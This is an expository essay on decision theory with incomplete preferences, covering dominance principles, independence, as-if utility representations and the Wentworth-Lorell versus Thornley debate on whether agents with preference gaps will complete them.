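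Bales and colleagues also question the comparison between the two games. Suppose the egg goes into the right box only if a die shows six. Prospectism now permits either box, but in a one-box game with a die she should still take the dollar. They think this shows that the reason to take the dollar in the one-box game was statewise dominance, which does not depend on equal chances. But a prospectist can explain the difference. With the die, the left box probably holds the egg and the right box probably holds the album, so she is again choosing mainly between the egg and the album. With the coin, each box is equally likely to hold either item, so the dollar is the only difference between her prospects.

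Their objection to counting reasons is stronger. A charity offers a man whose house has burnt down one of two boxes. A coin toss decided which box holds a voucher for a suit shop and which holds a voucher for a casual clothes shop. The charity adds a dollar to the right-hand box and, if the coin landed heads, a suit to each box.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Right box | Suit voucher, suit, dollar | Casual voucher, dollar |
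| Left box | Casual voucher, suit | Suit voucher |

He would much rather have the casual voucher and a suit than any result that includes the suit voucher, because he would then have clothes for every occasion. So he should take the left box. Yet the boxes give him the same chances of each voucher and of the suit, and only the right one has a dollar. Adding up the separate items gives the wrong answer because the value of a suit depends on which voucher comes with it. The example doesn't support taking the left box in Hare's case, though, because a dollar is worth the same to the woman whether she gets the egg or the album.

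A stronger version of competitiveness, though tempting, leads to cycles. It requires an agent to choose a competitive option whenever some options are competitive and others are not. Because it treats gaps as indifference, it requires the woman to choose in a circle among the three bets on a wheel described earlier. She would make each of these choices even if charged a cent, so she would lose money through the waiter's three offers.

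The weaker principle can also lead to a dominated result if she applies it to one choice at a time. Suppose there is a second pair of boxes, with another egg and another album in the opposite order, and again a dollar on the right. Taking both left boxes guarantees her an egg and an album, while taking both right boxes guarantees her the same plus two dollars. As with the two tickets at 0.6, she can avoid the loss by treating both choices as one.

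### Stochastic dominance

The requirement to take the right box also follows from stochastic dominance, which most decision theorists accept. One gamble stochastically dominates another if, for every possible outcome, it is at least as likely to yield something at least as good, and for some outcome it is more likely to do so. Suppose a fair coin is tossed, and one gamble pays $4 on heads and $2 on tails, while another pays $1 on heads and $3 on tails. The first stochastically dominates the second even though it pays less on tails, because it gives an even chance of $4 or $2, and the second gives an even chance of $3 or $1.

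The right box stochastically dominates the left, so anyone who accepts Competitiveness has to reject stochastic dominance as a general requirement. Ralf Bader concluded that principles like Competitiveness are false, but Ryan Doody and Miriam Schoenfield accept them.

Francis and Gustafsson (2025) side with Bader in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, assuming for the sake of argument that gaps are permissible. They first challenge the idea that the woman may adopt whatever attitude she would have with full information. Suppose one gamble gives her A+ on heads and A on tails, and another gives her A on heads and A+ on tails. Once she knows how the coin landed, she won't be indifferent between them, but before the toss she should be. So she can't always defer to her better-informed self, and a defender of Competitiveness has to explain why she may do so when that self has no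 preference.

They also offer a positive argument. Say that a person is coin-flip indifferent between two outcomes if she doesn't care which of them goes with heads and which with tails. The woman is presumably coin-flip indifferent between the egg and nothing, because having nothing is no better in any respect she cares about, so incomparability doesn't come into it. The same is true of the album and nothing. Now consider four gambles on three equally likely states:

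| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | Egg | Album | Nothing |
| G₂ | Nothing | Album | Egg |
| G₃ | Album | Nothing | Egg |
| G₄ | Album | Egg | Nothing |

1. G₁ and G₂ give the same result in state 2 and swap the egg and nothing in the other states. By Savage's Sure-Thing Principle, she can ignore a state in which two gambles have the same result, so she is indifferent between G₁ and G₂.
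2. Similarly, G₃ differs from G₂ only by a swap of the album and nothing, and G₄ differs from G₃ only by a swap of the egg and nothing. By transitivity, she is indifferent between G₁ and G₄.
3. G₁ and G₄ have the same result in state 3. Ignoring that state, she is indifferent between getting the egg in state 1 and the album in state 2, and getting them the other way round. So she is coin-flip indifferent between the egg and the album.
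4. Swapping the contents of the left box between heads and tails therefore makes no difference to her. After the swap, the right box is better by a dollar in each state, so she has to prefer it.

This is a good argument against Competitiveness because its only assumption about swapping outcomes concerns comparable outcomes. But it does assume the Sure-Thing Principle, a form of independence.

The philosopher Jeffrey Sanford Russell has pointed out that stochastic dominance needs a more careful definition when preferences are incomplete. Let (2, 0) be an outcome worth 2 in one respect and 0 in another, and suppose that a person prefers one outcome to another only if it is at least as good in both respects and better in one. One lottery gives a 70% chance of (2, 2) and a 30% chance of (0, 0). A second gives equal chances of (2, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 2). The usual definition implies that the first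 lottery dominates the second. For example, the first has a 70% chance of something at least as good as (2, 0), while the second has a two-thirds chance. But the first can also yield (0, 0), which is worse than every possible outcome of the second.

Lederman (2023) repairs the definition in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*. One lottery dominates another only if we can divide the outcomes of each into portions with matching probabilities, and pair each portion of the first with a portion of the second, so that every portion of the first is at least as good as its partner and at least one is better. No such pairing exists here, because (0, 0) has no suitable partner. In Hare's case, pairing A+ with A and B+ with B shows that the right box still dominates the left.

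### Negative Dominance

Lederman also proposes Negative Dominance, a principle that keeps some of the appeal of Competitiveness and is compatible with stochastic dominance. An agent who satisfies it strictly prefers lottery X to lottery Y only if she strictly prefers some possible outcome of X to some possible outcome of Y. The two outcomes need not occur in the same state, so the principle allows the woman to prefer the right box because she prefers A+ to A.

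The principle is hard to deny for complete preferences, where it implies only that Y is at least as good as X if every outcome of Y is at least as good as every outcome of X. But it conflicts with the unanimity rule if the agent has gaps in how she values outcomes.

Suppose the numbers (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) are now values in two respects rather than payoffs in two states. Whatever the relative weight of the two respects, a fair coin toss between the first two is worth 5 and (4, 4) is worth 4, so the unanimity rule requires her to strictly prefer the toss. But (10, 0) is worse than (4, 4) in one respect and (0, 10) is worse in the other, so she prefers neither to (4, 4), and Negative Dominance therefore forbids her to prefer the toss.

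The conflict doesn't arise for gaps that come only from belief. When the pairs were payoffs in two states, the final outcomes of the toss were 10 and 0, and any agent with a single utility function prefers 10 to 4. More generally, one lottery can have a higher expected utility than another only if at least one of its outcomes has a higher utility than some outcome of the other.

Lederman defends the principle with a consumer who owns some apples and oranges and has no settled exchange rate between them. She has no preference between keeping what she has, (0, 0), and a trade that gains four apples and loses two oranges, (4, −2). She also has no preference between (0, 0) and a trade that loses two apples and gains four oranges, (−2, 4). A fair coin toss between the trades gains her one apple and one orange on average, but she will get the result of only one of them, and she prefers neither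 to what she has.

### The conflict with independence

One could keep Negative Dominance and deny that an agent must value lotteries at their average in both respects. Lederman's main impossibility result shows that this isn't enough. For transitive preferences, he proves that the following premises are inconsistent:

- Pareto: an outcome that is at least as good in both respects is at least as good overall.
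- Converse Pareto: an outcome is at least as good overall only if it is at least as good in both respects.
- Unidimensional Expectations: if the outcomes of a lottery differ in only one respect, the agent is indifferent between the lottery and its average.
- Independence, in both directions.
- Negative Dominance.

The proof derives a preference for the coin toss between the two trades:

1. By Unidimensional Expectations, the consumer is indifferent between (0, 0) and an even chance of (4, 0) or (−4, 0). She is also indifferent between (0, 0) and an even chance of (0, 4) or (0, −4). By independence, she is therefore indifferent between (0, 0) and a lottery that gives each of these four outcomes a chance of one in four.
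2. Replace (−4, 0) with (−4, 4), and (0, −4) with (4, −4). Each change gives her four more oranges or four more apples and costs nothing, so by independence she prefers the new lottery to (0, 0).
3. Two of the new lottery's outcomes, (0, 4) and (−4, 4), differ only in apples, and an even chance of either is as good as (−2, 4). The other two, (4, 0) and (4, −4), differ only in oranges, and an even chance of either is as good as (4, −2). By independence, she is indifferent between the new lottery and an even chance of (−2, 4) or (4, −2).
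4. She therefore prefers this even chance to (0, 0). By Converse Pareto, she prefers neither of its outcomes to (0, 0), so she violates Negative Dominance.

Converse Pareto is an extreme assumption, since it implies that she wouldn't give up one orange for a thousand apples. But the proof uses it only to establish gaps between (0, 0) and each of the two trades in step 4, and someone who accepts very favourable trades can have both gaps. Lederman also proves a version without Unidimensional Expectations, so she can value each extra apple less than the last. In place of that assumption, this version requires only that suitable lotteries over apples alone, or oranges alone, have an equivalent outcome.

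Some assumption of this kind is necessary, because Negative Dominance and independence are compatible if the consumer's set contains every utility function that never decreases when she gains fruit. But she then has hardly any preferences between lotteries. For example, she has no preference between one apple for certain and an even chance of ten apples or none, because some of the functions assign no extra value to apples after the first and others assign no value to fewer than ten apples.

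Lederman therefore explores a theory that weakens independence. It requires the consumer to value a lottery at its average if she can compare all the possible outcomes with each other, but not otherwise. She prefers an even chance of (4, 4) or (−2, −2) to (0, 0), but she doesn't prefer an even chance of (4, −2) or (−2, 4) to (0, 0), though both lotteries average (1, 1). The theory satisfies Negative Dominance and the repaired form of stochastic dominance.

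However, its failures of independence are strange. She is indifferent between (0, 0) and each of the lotteries in step 1, one over apples and one over oranges, but not between (0, 0) and a coin toss between the two lotteries. Lederman points out that the usual explanation for violations of independence, a concern for security, doesn't apply here, so the theory needs a new justification.

These violations don't expose her to the money pump for independence, which works only if mixing reverses a strict preference. In the model that Lederman uses to prove his theory consistent, a strictly preferred lottery has a higher average in at least one respect and no lower average in the other. Mixing both lotteries with the same third lottery doesn't change which has the higher average in either respect, so mixing can replace a preference with a gap but can't reverse it.

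### Gaps between lives

In *Share the Sugar* (2024), later retitled *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears replace independence with a principle about what is good for each person. They consider whether one outcome is better than another, rather than what an agent prefers. In their example, Patricia could become an artist or a banker, and neither life would be better for her, even if she earned an extra $1,000 as an artist. Suppose a coin toss will decide her career and that of another person, Paul, for whom the two lives compare in the same way.

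| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First lottery | Patricia an artist, Paul a banker | Patricia a banker, Paul an artist |
| Second lottery | Both artists, Patricia with $1,000 more | Both bankers |

Both lotteries give each person an even chance of either career, but the second gives Patricia more money if she becomes an artist. The second lottery is better by a principle that Tarsney and colleagues call Personal Good. Under this principle, if each person has the same chance of existing in both lotteries, and one lottery gives some people stochastically dominant prospects and everyone else equally good ones, that lottery is better overall.

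Negative Dominance, however, implies that the second lottery isn't better. If the two careers are incomparable, an outcome with two artists is neither better nor worse than one with an artist and a banker, and the same goes for an outcome with two bankers. An extra $1,000 doesn't change this, so neither outcome of the second lottery is better than either outcome of the first.

The argument needs three further assumptions. First, outcomes and lotteries like those in the table must exist. Second, if two outcomes differ only in which of two incomparable lives one person has, the outcomes must be incomparable. Third, some small improvement or worsening must leave an outcome incomparable with two others at once. Counting an outcome as better whenever it is better for someone and not worse for anyone leads to cycles, for the same reason as the stronger version of Competitiveness does, with people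 in place of colours on the wheel. This is a problem for the objection that two artists, with Patricia earning more, are better than Patricia as an artist and Paul as a banker because the first outcome is better for her and not worse for him.

Tarsney and colleagues extend the argument to other gaps. If nonexistence replaces the banker's life, the same lotteries count against the view that adding a person with a certain kind of life makes an outcome neither better nor worse. Groups of people can also replace Patricia and Paul, which extends the argument to outcomes that are incomparable because, say, one has more equality and the other more total welfare. The extension to groups requires that swapping one distribution of lives for the other within a group produces a gap whatever happens to everyone else.

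They also argue from complete rankings of outcomes to complete rankings of lotteries. They start with a lottery over several equally likely outcomes and replace each outcome with an equally good one that involves different people. They then move all these people into a single state and leave the other states empty. This doesn't change anyone's chances, so by Personal Good the new lottery is exactly as good as the old one. Doing this to two lotteries lets them compare the lotteries by comparing two outcomes. The argument also assumes transitivity and stochastic dominance, and that any large enough group of people can realise any level of value. It covers lotteries with finitely many outcomes and rational probabilities.

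### Which principle to give up

The best argument for completeness is that it removes all these conflicts, at least in finite cases, because an agent with complete preferences can satisfy stochastic dominance, independence and Negative Dominance together. None of the arguments relies on precaution or on how a person should treat options she has lost. Lederman (2024) asks in *Of marbles and matchsticks* whether a puzzle of this kind shows that rationality requires complete preferences.

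However, none of the results shows that a person with gaps ends up with something worse by her own standards. If she chooses the toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10), she may end up with (10, 0) when she could have had (4, 4), but she doesn't prefer (4, 4). If she chooses (4, 4), she prefers neither possible result of the toss. Negative Dominance resembles a dominance principle in form, but someone can violate it without choosing a statewise dominated option or a dominated plan. Tarsney and colleagues also acknowledge that it seems backwards for principles about lotteries to settle whether an artist's life is comparable with a banker's, which looks like the more basic question.

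Tarsney and colleagues think the most natural option for someone who wants to keep gaps is to give up Negative Dominance. Egalitarians already have a reason to reject Personal Good, which ignores how equal people's lives turn out to be, but that reason has nothing to do with gaps. In infinite cases, even complete rankings can't satisfy both principles. Tarsney and colleagues describe two lotteries over ever larger populations. In the first, everyone who might exist has a two-in-three chance of a good life if they do exist, and in the second only a one-in-three chance. But the first is certain to produce negative total welfare and the second positive total welfare. One of the principles must therefore have exceptions whether or not there are gaps.

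Francis and Gustafsson give an everyday counterexample to Negative Dominance. A new employee can choose a salary of $160,000 with 35 days of holiday, or a fair coin toss between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days. If she values every dollar the same as any other dollar, and every day of holiday the same as any other day, she has a good reason to prefer the fixed package, because the coin toss gives her on average $10,000 less and five fewer days. She may prefer it to the coin toss even though she has no preference between the fixed package and either of the other two packages. On their view, she cares about money and holidays, and overall rankings of packages matter only because they reflect those concerns.

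The unanimity rule explains why such a preference is reasonable. Whatever the relative weight of the two respects, at least one of (10, 0) and (0, 10) is better than (4, 4). Each utility function in the set satisfies Negative Dominance, and the set violates it only because the functions disagree about which result is better. For someone who regards her gaps as indecision between several exchange rates, this is a convincing reason to give up Negative Dominance. But she must then also give up Competitiveness, which permits her to take (4, 4) whatever the coin would have yielded.

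Someone who thinks that no exchange rate between apples and oranges exists, even an unsettled one, may not be convinced that the toss is better just because it would be better at every rate. She can keep Negative Dominance and weaken independence instead, but her preferences will then depend on how she groups her choices. Two independent tosses between (4, −2) and (−2, 4) have an even chance of leaving her with (2, 2), which she prefers to (0, 0), so Negative Dominance lets her prefer accepting both tosses to accepting neither. But it doesn't let her prefer one toss to none, or a second toss to stopping after the first.

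## Whether undominated behaviour amounts to complete preferences

These principles conflict only for someone with gaps in her preferences, and some defenders of the Bayesian conclusion think the gaps make no practical difference. Whatever she thinks about the egg and the album, she always ends up taking something. They say that as long as she avoids dominated options, an observer can find a utility function that fits what she does. If decision theory is only about behaviour, her preferences are then complete in the relevant sense.

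An as-if representation is a utility and probability function that fits an agent's choices, whether or not the agent uses or endorses it. The idea came up in the comments on *Why Not Subagents?* by Wentworth and Lorell (2023), an essay on whether agents with gaps in their preferences will close them. One commenter thought that Thornley's policy of remembering what one has turned down makes an agent "behaviorally indistinguishable from an agent with complete preferences".

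Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024), in *Winning isn't enough*, accept that an agent whose behaviour can't be modelled as Bayesian is disposed to play dominated strategies. But they deny that this settles how anyone should make decisions. The arguments don't require a person to write down probabilities and utilities, and the prior that fits her choices afterwards, they write, "might have nothing to do with the beliefs you consciously endorse". She could represent her beliefs by a set of probabilities, use Petersen's rule to exclude dominated plans, and pick among the rest by some further principle, such as breaking as few moral rules as possible.

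So the commenter agrees with Clifton and DiGiovanni that undominated behaviour fits a Bayesian model, but whether it does depends on how much behaviour the model has to fit.

### One choice or two

The commenter was asking whether some utility function over final outcomes could have produced a single sequence of actions. Thornley gave the counterexample of an agent that trades A for B, trades B back for A, and then declines to trade A for B+. The commenter replied that a utility maximiser who likes A best could do the same, since it need not take the shortest route to A.

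That is correct, but a single sequence of choices is very easy to fit, because it ends in one outcome and any function that puts this outcome at the top will do. Even a woman who pays a dealer a dollar to leave fits a function on which she prefers having a dollar less. To exclude such functions, we can require the function to respect the strict preferences that the observer already knows about. If these are transitive and the outcomes are certain, some function fits exactly when she strictly prefers none of the outcomes she could have reached to the one she got. The observer can then put that outcome at the top and rank the others in any order that respects her preferences. So for a single sequence, having a utility function that fits is equivalent to not being dominated.

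The Maximization Rule permits some pairs of choices that no single utility function fits. For example, the woman may take the album (B) when offered the egg (A) or the album, and take the egg less a dollar (A−) when offered that or the album. A utility function that fits both choices must have u(B) ≥ u(A) and u(A−) ≥ u(B), so u(A−) ≥ u(A). But she strictly prefers the egg to the egg less a dollar, which requires u(A) > u(A−).

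She must get only one of the two menus. If she got both and kept what she took, she would have the album and the egg minus a dollar, when she could have had the album and the egg. It may therefore be hard to observe a person making both choices without a dominated result. It is easier with a computer program, because an observer can run two copies and give each a different menu.

Thornley describes another sign of a gap. Suppose a lottery gives the woman a 60% chance of the egg and a 40% chance of the album, and she can reverse the chances for one cent. She might refuse because she is indifferent between the prizes. But if the album comes with a dollar, reversing the chances is worth about 20 cents to an indifferent person, who would then pay the cent. If the woman has a gap, she may still refuse.

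### Equally good or not comparable

Danan (2005) explains in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness* that an observer who assumes completeness can infer a person's preferences from choices between pairs of options, apart from the usual difficulty of telling strict preference from indifference. Without that assumption the inference is harder, because a person who takes one option may be undecided between the two.

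Choices can still reveal a gap in a person's preferences, however. *Indifference or indecisiveness?* (Eliaz and Ok 2006) disputes the common belief that the preferences revealed by a person's choices must be complete. It relaxes a standard condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference. The axiom implies that if two options are both acceptable from one menu, then on any other menu that contains both, either both are acceptable or neither is. The table below shows why a person with a gap violates the axiom. It assumes that the observer knows every option the woman would accept, not only the one she takes.

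| Menu | Acceptable if egg and album are equally good | Acceptable if there is a gap |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | A or B | A or B |
| A−, B | B | A− or B |
| A+, B | A+ | A+ or B |
| A, A+, B | A+ | A+ or B |

If there is a preferential gap between the egg and the album, both are acceptable choices from the first menu, but adding A+ rules out only the egg. If the two were equally good, adding A+ would rule out both.

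Watching what someone takes doesn't reveal everything she would accept. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) addresses this problem with a multi-valued choice experiment, in which people can choose more than one option from a menu. Sometimes single choices are enough, though. Suppose the woman feels awkward about accepting money, and when her preferences don't decide the matter she favours the plain egg, then the album, then the egg with a dollar. She takes the plain egg from the first menu. From the last she takes the album, because the egg with a dollar rules out the plain egg, and her tie-breaking rule favours the album over the egg with a dollar. Adding an option she doesn't take has changed her choice from the plain egg to the album, which no fixed strict ranking of the three options can explain.

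The question came up again in 2026, in a discussion of a theorem that Peter Hammond had published in 1988. Grilo (2026), in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, posted a summary of it that the AI model Claude Opus 5 wrote and Hammond praised. The theorem concerns decision rules that determine which options are acceptable at every choice point of a decision tree. A rule may accept several options but must always accept at least one. Hammond's first three premises are:

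- Consequentialism: if two trees make the same consequences available, acceptable behaviour leads to the same consequences in both.
- Consistency: what is acceptable at a choice point depends only on the part of the tree that still lies ahead.
- Unrestricted domain: the rule applies to every finite decision tree with consequences of the relevant kind.

A rule that satisfies all three maximises preferences that are complete, transitive and independent. With a continuity premise, it maximises expected utility.

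DiGiovanni objected in the comments that the theorem shows only that someone can represent the agent's behaviour as complete. Grilo agreed and posted an explanation, apparently by Claude, that completeness comes almost entirely from the assumption that the rule always accepts something. According to this explanation, the result "cannot distinguish 'equally good' from 'not comparable'", because when the rule accepts both members of a pair, the theorem treats them as equally good, though an agent who found them incomparable would also accept both.

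This is true of a single pair, but the table shows that it is false of a rule for all menus. Hammond's premises rule out the behaviour in the last column:

1. From a menu of A, A− and B, the Maximization Rule accepts A and B but not A−.
2. Now present the same three options in two steps. The woman can keep A, or go on to choose between A− and B. By consequentialism, the acceptable results are still A and B, so it must be acceptable to go on.
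3. By consistency, once she has gone on, she may accept whatever she would accept from a menu of A− and B alone, which is either. A− is then an acceptable result, which contradicts step 2.

So the theorem does restrict behaviour, and consistency is the premise that excludes gaps. It plays the same role as Decision-Tree Separability in Gustafsson's argument. *Consequentialist constructions* (2012) likewise compares Hammond's approach to a framework with four explicit conditions, one of which is separability. A woman who keeps the album because she remembers turning down the egg violates consistency but loses nothing by it. DiGiovanni was right that the theorem doesn't determine what she should think about the egg and the album, but she can't satisfy its premises just by always choosing something.

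### A coin that chooses the menu

Suppose the woman knows that a fair coin will decide her options. If it lands heads, she can choose the egg or the album. If it lands tails, she can choose the egg minus a dollar or the album.

| Plan | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Her plan | Album (B) | Egg less a dollar (A−) |
| Both choices swapped | Egg (A) | Album (B) |

Both plans give her an even chance of the album. Otherwise, the first plan gives her the egg less a dollar and the second gives her the egg, so by independence she strictly prefers the second plan. She has no strict preference between the options on either menu taken alone.

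The coin doesn't have to be fair, provided she knows the odds and can randomise. If heads has a probability of 3/4, her plan gives her the album with probability 3/4 and the egg less a dollar otherwise. She could instead always take the album on tails, and take the egg with probability 1/3 on heads. She would still get the album with probability 3/4, but would otherwise get the egg without losing a dollar.

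The as-if reply is therefore much better for an agent who plans ahead with known odds than for a single sequence. If she has finitely many utility functions and can randomise over finitely many plans, then any undominated plan maximises the expected value of some weighted average of those functions, by the supporting-hyperplane proof. One exchange rate then fits what she would choose from every menu the plan covers, including menus she never faces.

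But having such a plan doesn't remove the gap in her preferences. One undominated plan is to take the egg or the egg less a dollar, whichever is on the menu. Another is to always take the album. If the album came with an extra dollar on both menus, she could still adopt either plan. Her choices within a plan fit a single exchange rate, but her preferences don't determine which rate that is.

A defender of gaps can also question the comparison between the two plans. The egg and the egg less a dollar come with different results of the coin toss, as in Hare's opaque boxes, so a defender of Competitiveness would allow her plan. That defence requires giving up stochastic dominance as well as independence.

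Someone who accepts both principles can still deny that she knows the odds. If the odds are uncertain enough, a plan like hers can be maximal, as it was when her chance of being offered the extra dollar ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. This defence lets her keep independence, but it works only where the odds really are unclear.

### Contracts for pizza

Wentworth and Lorell go further and conclude that agents with gaps in their preferences will tend to commit to more complete preferences, or change themselves to have them. In their example, John and David share a pizza and exchange it only if both prefer the new topping. Both men rank cheese worst and sausage best, but they disagree about the toppings in between.

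| Topping | John's utility | David's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

If John and David have mushroom and someone offers anchovy, John vetoes the trade. If they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni, David vetoes it. The two menus had the same pattern, with the album in place of anchovy, the egg in place of pepperoni, and the egg less a dollar in place of mushroom.

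Suppose the two situations are equally common. If John and David keep their vetoes, they eat mushroom half the time and anchovy half the time. If both give up their vetoes, they eat anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time, which raises John's average utility from 1.5 to 2 and David's from 2 to 2.5. They would both sign a contract to give up their vetoes.

If pepperoni is offered three times as often as anchovy, giving up his veto entirely would lower David's average from 2.5 to 2.25. The solution is to randomise the contract, so that John gives up his veto for certain and David gives up his with probability 1/3. They then eat as much anchovy as before, but pepperoni replaces all the mushroom, and each gains 0.25 on average.

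Wentworth and Lorell argue that such a contract is possible whenever an agent prefers one option to another and has no preference between a third option and either of them. The agent therefore has a reason to keep adding preferences until no such trio remains. Lack of preference is then transitive, and numbers can represent the ranking. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that "non-dominated strategy implies utility maximization". But the numbers they construct only rank outcomes, and expected utility also requires the right preferences over lotteries.

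Thornley replied that the loss comes from the veto rule, which compares each offer only with the current pizza. An agent that foresees the offers can avoid the loss by following Thornley's policy. One that doesn't foresee them won't know that it has missed anything, so it has no reason to change its preferences. He granted that a far-sighted designer might complete a short-sighted agent's preferences, a case Wentworth and Lorell also mention, but said this is different from an agent completing its own. A designer could also have reasons to leave the agent's preferences incomplete.

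Completing a short-sighted agent's preferences doesn't always help, either. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent first chooses between A and B. With 50% probability, choosing B would let it trade up to A+ later; otherwise, choosing A would let it trade up to B+. If the agent chooses A with probability p, its chance of missing an improvement is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 for any p, so the designer gains nothing by committing it to either option.

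Wentworth answered that foresight isn't enough, because an agent can think ahead without knowing which trades it will actually get. He also thought small decision trees were a poor model of realistic environments. Thornley responded that the agent can assign probabilities to later offers and compare the resulting lotteries. This is a good answer, and Petersen's results don't depend on the tree being small. But it also brings back the case of the coin, because an agent that compares whole plans under known probabilities will make John and David's improvement without a contract, and its plan will then fit one exchange rate. Wentworth and Lorell are right about how such an agent will behave, but it doesn't need to change its preferences to behave that way.

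They acknowledge that the contract may fail if John and David disagree about which offers will come. If John thinks pepperoni will rarely be offered and David thinks it will often be offered, there may be no odds for David's lottery that both find attractive. This corresponds to the case of the woman who doesn't know the odds of the two menus.

An agent may also lose its gaps even if they do it no harm. Agents usually have a reason to protect their preferences, because different preferences would lead them to make choices that look bad by their present standards. But Thornley concedes that turning a gap into a preference won't lead an agent to choose anything it now disprefers, so the agent doesn't have this reason to keep the gap. He calls this a serious limitation of his proposal to use gaps to make artificial agents safe.

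Another commenter suspected that Thornley's policy gradually completes an agent's preferences, since every refusal rules out some later options. Thornley agreed, but thought that this might take very long or never finish. The gap between the egg and the album can certainly remain after a few refusals. Suppose the woman has turned down each of them once in favour of the other. The policy now forbids her to take either with a dollar less, so she behaves like an indifferent person when an option gets worse. But she may still take the plain album over the egg with an extra dollar, which an indifferent person would not do.

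### Betting odds and beliefs

The same reasoning about known odds bears on Clifton and DiGiovanni's claim that the prior in an as-if representation might be unrelated to a person's beliefs. Suppose a woman's probabilities for an event E run from 0.3 to 0.7. A dealer will draw a price at random from 1 to 99 cents, and the woman may then buy or sell one ticket at that price that pays a dollar if E occurs. As with the trader's limit orders, buying at 40 cents and selling at 60 dominates refusing at both prices.

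Her plan is therefore undominated only if it has a cut-off price, below which she buys and above which she sells. An observer who learns that the cut-off is 52 cents can model her as giving E a probability of 0.52. If she expects random offers of this kind on every question she has a view about, her cut-offs must fit one probability function.

A critic of sets of probabilities can go further and argue that the probability function that fits the agent's choices must be in her set. On this argument, she should allow some chance of being asked to bet on any given question, so she has to settle her odds in advance, and she may settle only on odds that her beliefs permit. The critic is right about the example. A cut-off of 80 cents would have her buy at 75, a bad price under every probability in her set, so the cut-off has to lie between 30 and 70 cents. Her beliefs therefore limit which prior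 can fit her choices, and Clifton and DiGiovanni's phrase is too strong for this case.

But they don't single out 0.52. She could have planned with a cut-off of 40 or 60 cents without thinking E any less or more likely, and if another dealer replaces this one and offers different prices, she may choose again. The critic has shown that she must choose a number to bet with, and that it must be one her evidence allows. It doesn't follow that the evidence favours that number over the others, or that she should give it when someone asks how likely E is.

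### Drawing a utility function at random

A weaker proposal is that an undominated agent behaves as if it drew a utility function at random at the start of each problem and kept to it until the end, so no single function need fit its behaviour in every problem. The agent strictly prefers one option to another exactly when every function it might draw ranks the first option higher, as under the unanimity rule.

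This explains why the woman may take the album in one problem and the egg less a dollar in another, since she may draw a different function each time. It also explains why she never swaps the egg for the album and then the album for the egg less a dollar within one problem, since no function she might draw would recommend both swaps.

However, the proposal requires transitive strict preferences. The earlier agent strictly prefers A to B and B to C but has a gap between A and C. Offered only A and C, it may take C without making a dominated choice, since it doesn't prefer A to C. But every function that respects its other two preferences puts A above C, so no draw could lead it to take C.

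The random draw can also cause a loss itself. This happens when a fair coin decides between the two menus, if half of the functions the woman might draw rank the album above the egg and the other half rank it below the egg less a dollar. With the first kind, she takes the album on both heads and tails. With the second, she takes the egg on heads and the egg less a dollar on tails. Before the draw, she therefore has a 50% chance of the album, 25% of the egg and 25% of the egg less a dollar. If she instead planned to take the egg on heads and the album on tails, she would have an even chance of the album or the egg, which she prefers by independence. Each function's plan is undominated, but choosing between those plans at random is dominated. To avoid this, she has to compare the random procedure with her other plans before she uses it.

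## Whether people and machines have complete preferences

The claim that agents have complete preferences can be about how people or machines are, how a rational agent ought to be, or what capable agents will become. Experiments can test whether people have gaps in their preferences, but not whether those gaps are reasonable. Dominance arguments and intuitions about hard choices are relevant to whether they are reasonable. Predictions about machines also depend on how people build and train them.

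### Hard choices

The small-improvement argument for gaps applies the sweetening test to a hard choice. In an example by the philosopher Ruth Chang, someone compares a career in corporate law with one in philosophy and finds neither better. An extra $1,000 in salary would improve the legal career but needn't make it better than the philosophical one. By the sweetening test, there is a gap between the two careers.

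Raleigh objects in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring* that this argument assumes transitivity, and that a person who assumes completeness instead will conclude from the same judgements that the two careers are equally good and that transitivity fails. The example shows only that nobody who makes these judgements can satisfy both axioms. A defender of both axioms can reject the judgements, as the philosopher Donald Regan did. He held that a rational person would say only that she is uncertain how the careers compare.

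Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2024), in *Small amendment arguments*, work out exactly what the argument requires and show that it also works with a slight worsening or a change that makes no difference. Suppose a music lover is indifferent between two Bob Dylan concerts in Amsterdam. She prefers the second to a performance of *Tristan und Isolde* because of one song that Dylan sang only that night. She has no strict preference between the first concert and the opera. If indifference is transitive, she can't be indifferent between them either, so her preferences are incomplete.

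A principle weaker than transitivity, which Gustafsson calls Strong Acyclicity, is enough to show that the person's preferences have a gap somewhere. It rules out any chain of weak preferences that leads back to its start through a strict one. If she were indifferent between the philosophical career and both legal careers, she would consider the original legal career at least as good as philosophy, and philosophy at least as good as the better-paid legal career. But she strictly prefers the better-paid legal career to the original, which would complete such a chain. She must therefore have a gap between philosophy and at least one of the legal careers, though the principle doesn't determine which.

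Van Hees and colleagues point out that, without this principle, her judgements also fit complete preferences, since she may be indifferent between philosophy and each legal career. She could then still choose a best option from every menu, but she would be exposed to Gustafsson's money pump for Strong Acyclicity. They conclude that the example may be a problem for rational choice only if her preferences are complete.

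This reverses the usual worry about preference gaps, but it doesn't establish that real people have such gaps. Raleigh cites Messerli and Reuter's study of how people respond to hard choices, which suggests that a significant majority violate transitivity. If so, many people regard the options in a hard choice as equally good even when a small improvement to one doesn't make them prefer it.

### Letting people say that they don't know

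Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, asked 639 online participants to compare simple gambles whose payoffs depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. For example, one gamble paid $2 for a verb and $14 for any other word. Each participant compared 25 gambles with each of two reference gambles. In each comparison, they could rank one gamble higher, rank both exactly the same, or say they didn't know how they ranked them.

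Nielsen and Rigotti told people that an algorithm would learn from their answers and then pick a gamble for them in a comparison they hadn't seen. The algorithm ignored any pair they said they couldn't rank, so people with no clear preference had a reason to say so. Paying them for every choice would have forced them to choose.

Thirty-nine percent of the participants said at least once that they didn't know, but this answer made up only about 3% of all responses. Those who gave it did so in an average of 3.3 of their 50 comparisons.

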